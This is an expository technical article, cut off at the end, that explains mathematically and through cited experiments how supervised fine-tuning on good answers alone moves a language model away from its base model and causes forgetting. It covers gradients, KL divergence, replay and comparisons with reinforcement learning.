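# How supervised fine-tuning on good answers alone shifts a language model away from its base model

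## What training on good answers alone does to a model's outputs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further, after its initial training on general text, by raising the probability it gives to a set of example responses. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, write out solutions to mathematics problems or operate software tools. Usually the set contains only good responses to imitate and none marked as bad, which makes the data *positive-only*.

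Fine-tuning on good answers alone usually makes a model better at the task in the examples. But it also moves the probabilities of the model's responses away from those of the base model (the model before this round of fine-tuning), and it can move them much further than the new task requires. The model sometimes also gets worse at tasks the examples didn't cover. Researchers have observed this many times but still disagree about why it happens. The arithmetic of a single training step makes their disagreement easier to follow.

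### The loss and its gradient

A language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and to use the model is to draw a response from this distribution. The drawing happens in small steps. Responses consist of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the network computes a score, or *logit*, $z_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

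$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The SFT loss is minus the logarithm of that product for the example response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss reaches zero only if the model gives every token of the example a probability of one. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes this as training toward a "one-hot" target, a distribution with 1 on the demonstrated token and 0 on everything else. This target is nearly always too strict a description of a good answer. A prompt may have several correct lines of reasoning and many possible phrasings, so the demonstrated token is rarely the only valid one, as Xie and colleagues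 point out.

To see what one step of training does, take a single position where the demonstrated token is $y$. The loss there is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term has slope −1 with respect to $z_y$ and slope 0 with respect to every other logit. The slope of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is just $p_k$. Adding them gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

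which is the model's prediction minus the one-hot target. Gradient descent moves each logit against its slope. So the logit of the demonstrated token goes up in proportion to $1 - p_y$, and every other logit goes down in proportion to that token's own current probability. Whether the other token would have been a good choice plays no part in the formula.

### One question with three answers

Suppose a question has three possible answers, each treated as a single token. A and B are valid, and C is wrong. The base model gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, so it is right 90% of the time. Every demonstration shows B, perhaps because that is how their writer happens to phrase things.

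The first update changes the three logits in the proportions −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. It lowers the good answer A's logit six times as much as the wrong answer C's, only because the base model was six times as likely to give A.

These changes are measured in logits. Softmax rescales everything to sum to one, so an answer whose logit falls only a little can still gain probability. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, converts changes in logits to changes in log-probability by multiplying them by the matrix $I - \mathbf{1}p^\top$, which subtracts the probability-weighted average change from each one. In the example that average is −0.16, so the log-probabilities start to move in the proportions −0.44 for A, +0.86 for B and +0.06 for C. The wrong answer, C, gains very slightly at first and begins to lose probability only when A's probability has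 dropped to about 0.56.

In a real network the logits are not free to move separately. They all depend on the same weights, so a step that changes them for one prompt changes them for other prompts too. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits the effect of an update into three factors, which for a single token look like this:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

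Here $x$ is the training prompt, $x'$ is any prompt whose predictions we want to track, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient derived above. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the weights couple the two prompts, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the softmax correction that let answer C gain probability. When $\mathcal{K}$ is large, a push toward B on one question also shifts predictions on other questions. This is how training on one task can affect abilities that the examples don't cover.

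Ren tested this account on small open models, from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Ren fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples from a dataset of prompts and preferred responses, and tracked the log-probabilities of the demonstrated response and several other kinds of response on 500 of the same prompts. The log-probability of the demonstrated response rose throughout, while that of scrambled strings of tokens fell steadily. Rewordings of the demonstrated response rose at first and fell later. Ren attributes this to two effects. Similarity to the demonstration raises a rewording's probability, while normalisation lowers the probability of everything but the demonstration, and the first effect weakens as the model becomes confident in the demonstrated response. The three-answer example therefore underestimates the probability of close paraphrases in a real model, at least early in training.

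The probability of answers to *other* questions in the training set also kept rising, although those answers made no sense as replies to the prompt. Ren hypothesizes that this is why SFT can worsen hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods).

### How to measure the shift

The usual measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another is the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

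KL(P || Q) is the average of $\log(P/Q)$ over responses drawn from $P$, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and has no upper limit. The order of the distributions matters, because KL(base || tuned) is large when the tuned model rarely gives responses that the base model often gave, while KL(tuned || base) is large when the tuned model often gives responses that the base model hardly ever gave.

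Some kind of fine-tuning might turn the base model in the example into either of two models. The first puts nearly all of its probability on B. The second halves the wrong answer's probability and divides the freed probability between A and B in their original ratio of two to one.

| Model | A (valid) | B (valid) | C (wrong) | Correct | Loss on B | KL(base \|\| tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
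| Base | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 90% | 1.20 | 0 |
| B-heavy | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.11 | 1.23 nats |
| Trimmed | 0.633 | 0.317 | 0.05 | 95% | 1.15 | 0.02 nats |

Both tuned models have the same accuracy, 95%, but KL(base || tuned) is about sixty times larger for the B-heavy model. In the other order, KL(tuned || base), the divergence is 0.83 for the B-heavy model and 0.02 for the other. Yet the SFT loss is far lower for the B-heavy model, because with these demonstrations the loss depends only on the probability of B.

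If SFT on B keeps repeating the small step from the example, C falls to 0.05 only when A has fallen to about 0.13 and B has risen to about 0.82. That point is 0.68 nats from the base model. This path never passes through the trimmed model, which has the same accuracy.

The result depends on the mix of good answers as well as their quality. Suppose the demonstrations showed A two thirds of the time and B one third. The average target would then be (0.667, 0.333, 0), and the first update would change the logits in the proportions +0.067, +0.033 and −0.1. The data would still contain only good answers, but this update would lower the logit of only the wrong answer.

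"Forward KL" has two meanings in this literature. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for KL(data || model), which is the SFT loss minus a constant, the entropy of the data, that training cannot change. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) and *PG-SFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning software agents, use it for KL(base || tuned), the distance from the starting point. The statements "SFT minimises the forward KL" and "SFT increases the forward KL" can therefore both be correct. "KL from base" is a clearer name for the distance, and "forward-KL training" is a clearer name for fitting a model by minimising KL(data || model).

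For a real model nobody can sum over all possible responses, so researchers usually work token by token. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) gives a typical recipe: feed both models the same question and answer, compute KL(base || tuned) over the vocabulary at each position, and average over the $T$ tokens of the answer,

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k} p^{\text{base}}_{t,k} \log \frac{p^{\text{base}}_{t,k}}{p^{\text{tuned}}_{t,k}}$$

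On 120 held-out records of agents at work, *PG-SFT* reports a per-token divergence from the base model of 0.0732 nats for plain SFT, and 0.0431 for SFT with an added penalty on distance from the base model. These figures are not directly comparable to the 1.23 in the table, which treats an answer as a single unit. Divergences at successive tokens add up along a response (exactly, on average, when the preceding tokens are sampled from the base model), so a few hundredths of a nat per token can mean a large difference between two distributions over whole responses.

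### Who writes the good answers

Positive-only data commonly comes from people, a stronger model, or the model being trained. When a stronger model writes the responses, it is called the *teacher* and the model in training is the *student*. When the model answers the prompts itself, a filter keeps only the answers that pass some check. Chen and colleagues used both kinds of model-written data and trained only on correct responses. One dataset came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is many times larger than most of the students, and the other came from each student's own starting version.

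Data is *on-policy* when the current version of the model produced it, and *off-policy* when it comes from anywhere else. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a model that chooses outputs.) *Off-model* data is off-policy data that a different model or a person wrote. A model's own saved answers are on-policy at the first update. Once that update changes the weights, they become off-policy, but they are still not off-model because an earlier version of the same model wrote them.

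### Forgetting, and the comparison with reinforcement learning

Drift is a change in probabilities, and it need not do any harm. *Forgetting* is the harm: a fall in performance on tasks other than the one in training. Chen and colleagues define it as an average. Let $\mathcal{A}(\pi, \mathcal{T})$ be the accuracy of model $\pi$ on task $\mathcal{T}$, and let $\mathcal{T}'_1, \dots, \mathcal{T}'_M$ be the non-target tasks. Then

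$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left[ \mathcal{A}(\pi_{\text{base}}, \mathcal{T}'_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_{\text{tuned}}, \mathcal{T}'_j) \right]$$

A negative value means average accuracy on the other tasks rose. In one of their runs, SFT on responses from the 70B teacher raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on an arithmetic task by 10.4 percentage points, while its average accuracy on the non-target tasks fell by 29.2 points. Those tasks covered instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and safety. This average depends on which tasks are included, and a gain on one can offset a loss on another.

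Researchers normally measure KL divergence from the base model on prompts from the target task, and measure forgetting on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues proposed that the first predicts the second. This doesn't follow from how the two quantities are defined, so it needs experiments to support it.

Much of the evidence about SFT comes from comparing it with reinforcement learning (RL), which caused less forgetting in several studies. In RL the model writes its own responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely and, in most versions, the worse ones less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues compare the two losses. SFT minimises $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ averaged over responses from the dataset. RL minimises $-A(x,y) \log \pi(y \mid x)$ averaged over responses from the model itself, where the *advantage* $A(x,y)$ is the reward of a response relative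 to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. So RL differs from SFT in using responses the model wrote itself and in having negative examples, which are responses with a negative advantage that training pushes the model away from.

Most of these comparisons use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) as the RL algorithm, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers, 64 in the original work, and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. In the example, a group of ten answers from the base model might contain A six times, B three times and C once. If valid answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so each valid answer has an advantage of about +0.33 and the wrong one has −3. Without GRPO's other terms, the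 first update would change the logits of A, B and C in the proportions +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3.

Many RL methods, including GRPO in its original form, add a penalty on KL(tuned || reference), where the reference is usually the starting model. Chen and colleagues note that when the reference is the starting model, maximising reward minus this penalty is the same as minimising KL(model || target), where the target is the base distribution with high-reward responses scaled up. This is reverse-KL training, which puts the two distributions in the opposite order to SFT.

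There are five competing explanations for why positive-only SFT shifts a model as far as it does. The first is that training only on new data does nothing to preserve old behaviour. The second is that the model did not write the answers it is trained on, and the third is that the data contains no negative examples. The fourth is that the shift comes from a small number of tokens to which the base model gave low probability. The fifth is that the optimisation moves the weights too far or too fast.

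## The view that new data alone gives no reason to keep old behaviour

The simplest explanation of the shift is that the SFT loss measures only how well the model fits the new examples and has no term for preserving the model's other abilities. On this view, the shift can happen even with sound data and a sound optimiser, because a model that drops its old behaviour can have a lower loss than one that keeps it.

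### SFT as forward-KL training

Fix a prompt and call the distribution of its example responses $p$. Averaged over $p$, the SFT loss is KL(data || model) plus the constant entropy of the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[-\log \pi(y)] = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} - \sum_y p(y) \log p(y) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) + H(p)$$

The divergence weights each response by $p(y)$, so a response that never occurs in the data has weight zero. Its probability under $\pi$ affects the loss only by reducing the probability left for responses that do occur. The loss is lowest when $\pi = p$, which gives responses absent from the data zero probability.

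### A model with one old part and one new part

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn this observation into theorems. They use a deliberately small model, which they take from Chen and colleagues, with only two kinds of output. Old behaviour has the distribution $p_o$ and new behaviour has the distribution $p_n$. The learner is a mixture with a part for each:

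$$q_\beta(y) = \beta\, q_o(y) + (1-\beta)\, q_n(y)$$

The weight $\beta$ is the share of the model's outputs that come from the old part. Ideally, training would end at a mixture $p_\alpha = \alpha p_o + (1-\alpha) p_n$, which includes the new behaviour and keeps a share $\alpha$ of the old. SFT on new data alone fits the model to $p_n$.

The result is easiest to see when the two kinds of output are disjoint, so that no response could belong to both. Every training example then falls where $q_o$ is zero and the model's probability is just $(1-\beta)\,q_n(y)$. Substituting this into the divergence gives

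$$\mathrm{KL}(p_n \,\|\, q_\beta) = \sum_y p_n(y) \log \frac{p_n(y)}{(1-\beta)\,q_n(y)} = \log \frac{1}{1-\beta} + \mathrm{KL}(p_n \,\|\, q_n)$$

The last term does not depend on $\beta$. The first term is 1.39 nats at $\beta = 0.75$, 0.29 nats at $\beta = 0.25$ and zero at $\beta = 0$, so the best model under this loss has no old behaviour. The old part $q_o$ does not appear in the result, so minimising the loss would remove it even if it matched $p_o$ perfectly.

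Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that the optimum stays at $\beta = 0$ when the two kinds of output overlap, provided they are not identical. If $\phi$ is the logit that sets $\beta$, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\phi} = \beta - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_n}[r_o(y)]$$

where $r_o(y)$ is the probability, according to the model, that response $y$ came from its old part. This has the same form as the gradient for a single token: the model's current share minus the share that the data support. For two bell curves six standard deviations apart and $\beta = 0.75$, their bound puts the subtracted term below 0.01, so almost the full 0.75 pushes the old weight down.

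They also prove that under gradient descent with very small steps, $\beta$ keeps falling toward zero. In the disjoint case $d\beta/dt = -\beta^2(1-\beta)$, so the decline slows sharply as $\beta$ gets small. Going from 0.25 to 0.025 takes about eight times as long as going from 0.75 to 0.25. A run that stops early can therefore keep a good deal of old behaviour that would be lost at the optimum.

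A behaviour can also be lost while keeping its weight. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan distinguish *mass forgetting*, in which the weight $\beta$ falls to zero, from *old-component drift*, in which $\beta$ stays positive but the old part itself changes. After training, a model that used to write proofs might almost never write one, or it might write them as often as before but get more of them wrong. The theorem about SFT concerns only the weight. If the two parts have separate parameters and disjoint outputs, the old part's weight falls during training on new data, but the part itself doesn't change.

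### Replay in theory

The remedy that this explanation implies is *replay*, which means mixing examples of old behaviour into the new training data. If a share $\lambda$ of the data is old, SFT fits the model to $\lambda p_o + (1-\lambda) p_n$. In the disjoint case, with both parts of the model correct, the divergence becomes

$$\lambda \log \frac{\lambda}{\beta} + (1-\lambda) \log \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\beta}$$

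This is zero at $\beta = \lambda$ and positive everywhere else, so the model keeps old behaviour in exactly the proportion found in the data. The same holds when the outputs overlap.

This works only if the old examples are in the training data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also consider blending a fixed share of old behaviour into the model's outputs while training only on new data. The trainable weight on old behaviour still goes to zero, leaving only the fixed share.

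### Reverse KL and its target

For RL they reach the opposite conclusion. They model RL as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\alpha)$ and show that the minimum is at $\beta = \alpha$, so the old behaviour keeps its intended weight. If the old part is already correct, there is very little pressure on it to change. For two bell curves, this pressure shrinks as $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is the distance between them in standard deviations.

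But the comparison is uneven, because $p_\alpha$, unlike $p_n$, contains the old behaviour by definition. Forward KL with $p_\alpha$ as its target also has its minimum at $\beta = \alpha$, which is the replay theorem with $\lambda = \alpha$. Reverse KL with $p_n$ as its target is infinite in the disjoint case for every $\beta$ above zero. The two theorems therefore differ mainly because of their targets, not the direction of the divergence.

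The target of KL-penalised RL is the base distribution with high-reward responses scaled up. This target contains the old behaviour, which is a reason to give RL the richer target, but how much it contains depends on the rewards. Suppose the base model gives weight 0.75 to old outputs, which get a reward of 0, and 0.25 to new outputs, which get 1. A penalty with coefficient $c$ multiplies the new outputs' probability by $e^{1/c}$ before rescaling. At $c = 1$, the old weight in the target is 0.52. At $c = 0.05$, the value in the RL runs of Chen and colleagues, it is less than one part in a hundred million. So a sizeable $\alpha$ requires either a much stronger penalty or old behaviours that also receive rewards. In most of their language-model runs, RL without any penalty also forgot about as little as RL with it, which the penalty can't explain.

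The direction of the KL can still affect the path training takes before it reaches an optimum. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves on a line. Their target had 75% of its weight in an old peak at −3 and 25% in a new peak at 3.5. Forward-KL training drew samples only from the new peak, while reverse-KL training drew them from the model itself. They measured how much of each peak the model's curve covered and stopped a run when coverage of the new peak had risen by 0.9.

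In the first simulation, the model is a single bell curve that starts near the old peak, so it can't reach the new peak without losing coverage of the old one. That coverage fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. Forward KL loses slightly less because it stretches the curve across both peaks.

In the second case, the model has two bell curves, one near the old peak and a spare one at 0.5. Forward KL stretched the spare curve and then took weight from the old one, and coverage of the old peak fell by 0.12. Reverse KL moved the spare curve to the new peak and left the old one largely intact. Chen and colleagues think this case is closer to a language model, which starts with many modes.

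The figure of 0.12 is far from the total loss in the theorem because the run stopped long before the optimum. The set-up also suits reverse KL. The spare curve starts with a weight of 0.25, exactly what the target requires, so no weight has to move between the curves. The learning rates also differed, with forward KL reaching the required gain at 0.15 but failing to learn the new peak at 0.01, the rate used for reverse KL. Reverse KL protects the old peak only when the spare curve starts close enough to the new one. That distance is 3 units in the main simulation, and as Chen and colleagues increased it from 4 to 6, reverse KL began to forget too.

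### From one pool of outputs to separate prompts

The theorems and the simulations share a larger simplification. They put all outputs in one pool, where more of one behaviour must mean less of another. A language model has a separate distribution for every prompt, and researchers usually measure forgetting on prompts that were absent from training. If old and new prompts never coincide, the loss with replay (apart from the constant entropy) is

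$$(1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new}}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_n(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot|x)\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{old}}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_o(\cdot|x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot|x)\big)$$

A sufficiently flexible model can bring both terms to zero for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. It then keeps all of its old behaviour on old prompts, whatever the replay share. Without replay, the second term vanishes and the loss is the same whether the model keeps or discards its old behaviour on those prompts. This result is weaker than the mixture theorem.

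The one-pool picture also fits poorly with how researchers measure forgetting. In the disjoint mixture, a small weight $\beta$ on the old behaviour adds $\log(1/\beta)$ to the loss on an old text only once, however long the text is. Even at $\beta = 10^{-6}$, this adds 13.8 nats, or about 0.013 nats per token over a text of 1,024 tokens. Once a prompt or a few opening words make clear which behaviour is wanted, its small share of the pool hardly matters. Benchmarks supply the prompt, so a large fall in a benchmark score must come mainly from a change in how the model responds to that prompt.

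Because the model uses the same weights for all prompts, an update for a new prompt also changes its predictions for old ones. The coupling $\mathcal{K}$ in Ren's decomposition represents this effect, and without old data nothing in the loss corrects the change. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 2 million parameters on four digit-manipulation tasks in turn: addition, reversal, sorting and addition modulo 1000. Each prompt identified its task (an addition began with "add"), so no prompt had one correct answer in an old task and another in a new one. Accuracy on earlier tasks still collapsed as the model learned each new one. When the researchers mixed in examples of the earlier tasks, sampled from a frozen copy of the model, the forgetting disappeared.

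The model does need to be flexible enough. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which left it little spare capacity. When they fine-tuned it on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English, even with a penalty for changing its old predictions. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Replay makes the loss depend on the model's behaviour on old prompts, but it can't add capacity to a model that has little to spare.

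The lack of old prompts in training also can't fully explain why SFT causes so much forgetting. RL on a single task doesn't train on old prompts either, yet it caused far less forgetting in experiments by Chen and colleagues.

### How much replay language models need

If $\beta = \lambda$ were the right guide, 1% of replay would preserve 1% of the old behaviour. In practice it can preserve much more. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 fine-tuning experiments on models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. The new data came from twelve domains, such as emails, legal texts and mathematics problems, and the replay share ranged from zero to 5%. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the original pretraining text. A share of 1% was enough to prevent most of the rise, with little effect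 on the new domain. The rise follows the formula

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} = A\, \frac{D^{b}}{\big((1 + B\lambda)\,N\big)^{a}} + E$$

where $D$ is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants fitted for each domain. $B$ measures how effective replay is. By the fitted values, a 1% share divides the first term by about 28 for mathematics problems, which are unlike the pretraining text, and by about 2 for Wikipedia, which resembles it and causes less forgetting to begin with.

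These models had no instruction tuning, and the replay came from their actual pretraining data. For most open models, that data is not public. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) used public web text instead. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of each of five writing tasks. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. In some runs they added a penalty on KL(tuned || base), computed on the new task's prompts. The table gives the average fall in points on six general benchmarks.

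| Replay passages per new example | No KL penalty | Coefficient 0.001 | Coefficient 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 2.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Without a penalty, one replay passage per example removed about two thirds of the forgetting, and further passages removed little more. Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause of the rest, because forgetting without replay or a penalty grew with model size, from 9.3 points to 20.9. The top row suggests that retention does not require old data. A penalty on new prompts alone cut the fall from 15.4 points to 1.2, though the larger coefficient also reduced the gain on the new tasks from 2.5 points to 1.8. This could be because the model uses the same weights for old and new prompts, so a constraint on new prompts can preserve behaviour on old ones, just as training on new prompts can damage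 it.

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, found much less benefit from a penalty of this kind. They taught three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters new facts from 9,600 question–answer pairs. Plain SFT lowered scores on five general benchmarks by an average of 28.1 points. With a penalty on KL(base || tuned) at the positions of the new answers, scores still fell by 20.6 points. Applying the same penalty instead to responses that the initial model had written to general instructions, one for each new example, reduced the fall to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as under plain SFT. The two studies differ in the direction of the KL, the strength of the penalty and the use of LoRA or full fine-tuning, so it is hard to say why their results for new prompts disagree.

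Shi and colleagues point out that such a penalty acts directly only at the positions where it is computed and affects other contexts through the shared parameters. The choice of context should therefore matter as well as the amount of replay, and their results support this. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, scores fell by an average of 43 points when the penalty was computed on the new answers, 14 when it was computed on text the model generated without a prompt, and about 3 when it was computed on responses to instructions. The unprompted text contained just as many tokens as the responses.

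When replay uses a substitute for the original training data, the choice of loss also matters. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and replayed text from another model's pretraining set. Ordinary next-token training on that text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. A KL penalty that kept the model's predictions on the same text close to its original ones removed nearly all the forgetting. They suggest that next-token training made the model learn another new distribution. This fits the theory, in which replay restores old behaviour only if the replayed responses represent that behaviour. Riemer and colleagues replayed web text successfully with an ordinary next-token loss, so their text may have been closer to what their models had already learned.

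Replay can even help with the new task, which the mixture theorem does not predict. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models with 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction data. In all three domains, some replay of general web text gave a lower loss on held-out examples of the new domain than no replay, and the largest improvement was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much new data. Code tolerated less replay than the other two. With 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay raised success at web navigation by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. The theorem assumes unlimited new data, but a model can overfit a small dataset. Bethune and colleagues attribute a similar benefit in their experiments to reduced overfitting.

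Developers already use replay in full-scale training. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, on a mixture that includes some of the model's original post-training data along with responses from the unmodified model. But developers have no standard proportion of replayed data to copy. In *Finetune Once*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried one, three and five parts of general data to each part of domain data, and report that the best ratio for one domain rarely suits another. Searching for the best ratio takes a lot of compute, since trying every whole-number ratio from 1:1 to 1:5 means processing twenty times as much data as the domain set contains.

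## The view that the harm comes from answers the model did not write

RL can avoid most forgetting without replaying old data, so the absence of that data can't fully explain why SFT causes forgetting. Another explanation is that the harm comes from training on answers the model did not write, which is common in SFT, whereas RL trains the model on its own answers. On this view, imitation does little harm if the model was already fairly likely to give the answers it imitates.

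### Trade-off curves for SFT and RL

A model that learns less usually forgets less too, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings, rather than one per method, and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that SFT and RL each reached. They started from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and trained it separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, where the model has to write correct calls to software. The settings they list allow 80 combinations for SFT and ten for RL. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty.

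Both methods used the same prompts. For mathematics, the SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model. The researchers sampled up to 16 responses per problem and kept one with the right final answer, which gave them data for 96% of the problems. They collected the chemistry answers from GPT-4o in the same way.

They then plotted each model's accuracy on the new task against its performance on six benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. For each method, they kept the models within two points of the *Pareto frontier* (the models that can't be improved on one measure without doing worse on the other) and fitted a curve through them.

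The RL curves were almost flat, meaning that scores on the old benchmarks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. The SFT curves sloped down, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large drop on the old benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the old performance at moderate accuracy on the new task, then lost it quickly as that accuracy approached its highest values. Mathematics may have come out worst because R1 writes long chains of reasoning that a 3B instruct model would rarely produce, but the experiment did not isolate that cause. A robot-control model with 7 billion parameters showed the same contrast between RL and SFT when it learned to pick up a can in simulation.

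*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for the same 3B language model on science questions, and adds that SFT learned the new task faster. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry experiment with 7B and 14B models, but only for SFT, and found the same downward slope. They did not check whether RL's advantage stays the same at those sizes.

### The closest distribution that is always right

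The theoretical argument for this view begins with *rejection sampling*: draw answers from a model and discard the wrong ones. If the model gives answer $y$ the probability $p(y)$, and $S$ is the set of correct answers, the answers that remain follow the distribution $p(y \mid S) = p(y)/p(S)$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a lemma that of all the distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL(new || old) to the distribution sampled from. The proof takes one line. Any always-correct distribution $q$ has all its probability inside $S$, where $p(y) = p(S)\,p(y \mid S)$, so

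$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the other term is zero only when $q = p(\cdot \mid S)$.

In the three-answer example, rejection sampling turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (2/3, 1/3, 0), so $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{base})$ is $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$ nats. A model that always gives B is also always correct, but its divergence is 1.204 nats because the first term adds $\log 3$. The lemma does not cover KL from base, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{base} \,\|\, \text{model})$, which is infinite for any model that gives C zero probability, although a real model never reaches exactly zero.

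RL with a reward $R(y)$ of 1 or 0 applies this filter at every step. When the current model $\pi$ samples its own answers, its average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \pi(S)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid S)}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an SFT update on the model's own correct answers, multiplied by the model's current accuracy. In the example, it changes the logits of A, B and C by +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09. SFT on someone else's answers would change the logits in the same proportions if those answers contained A twice as often as B. The update therefore depends on the distribution of answers, regardless of who wrote them, and sampling from the model is a simple way to get the distribution the lemma calls for.

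Shenfeld and colleagues then consider what happens when training alternates between filtering the current model's answers and refitting the model to what remains. Their theorem gives the limit as

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $P^*$ is the set of distributions that are always correct, and $\Pi$ is the set of distributions the model can represent. In words, of all the perfect policies within its reach, RL finds the one closest to where it started.

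The theorem assumes a finite set of answers and a 0-or-1 reward. $\Pi$ must be an exponential family (a set of distributions whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, up to normalisation) that gives every answer some probability, and it must contain a perfect policy. As stated, these last two conditions conflict if any answer is wrong, because a perfect policy gives wrong answers zero probability. The perfect policy therefore has to be a limit that the family approaches. Each refit must also be exact, or have errors that add up to a finite total. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family and may not converge to exactly this solution.

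The condition on refitting matters even in the example. An exact refit moves the model straight to (2/3, 1/3, 0). Small gradient steps on the logits raise A faster than B, because A is already more likely. A is about 2.4 times as likely as B when C has fallen to 5%, and about four times as likely when C has fallen to 1%. So the model drifts toward A alone, which the theorem does not predict. But the drift is slow. At 95% accuracy, the model trained this way is only 0.024 nats from the base model, compared with 0.68 for SFT on B.

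*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) extends the argument to cover forgetting as well as distance from the base model, using a linear model that outputs a single token. In this model, correct demonstrations can cause forgetting if they favour one style of correct answer, because learning the style can move the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. RL avoids this if the model starts with no preference among correct answers and training follows the exact average gradient. If the model starts with a preference, RL can strengthen it, as in the three-answer example.

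### Three tasks and four models

Chen and colleagues ran the broadest test with language models. They used Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion, all tuned to follow instructions. They trained each model on one of three tasks: the instruction-following test IFEval, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) or Countdown, where the model writes an equation that combines given numbers to reach a target number. The training sets had between 10,000 and 13,000 prompts. They measured forgetting on the two tasks left out of training, as well as on the MATH benchmark and two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

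SFT trained on the 70B teacher's correct answers, and GRPO sampled five answers per prompt. The researchers also ran REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that uses the reward directly instead of comparing it with the rewards of other answers. The table gives results for the two larger models in percentage points. "Drop" is the average fall on non-target tasks, which measures forgetting.

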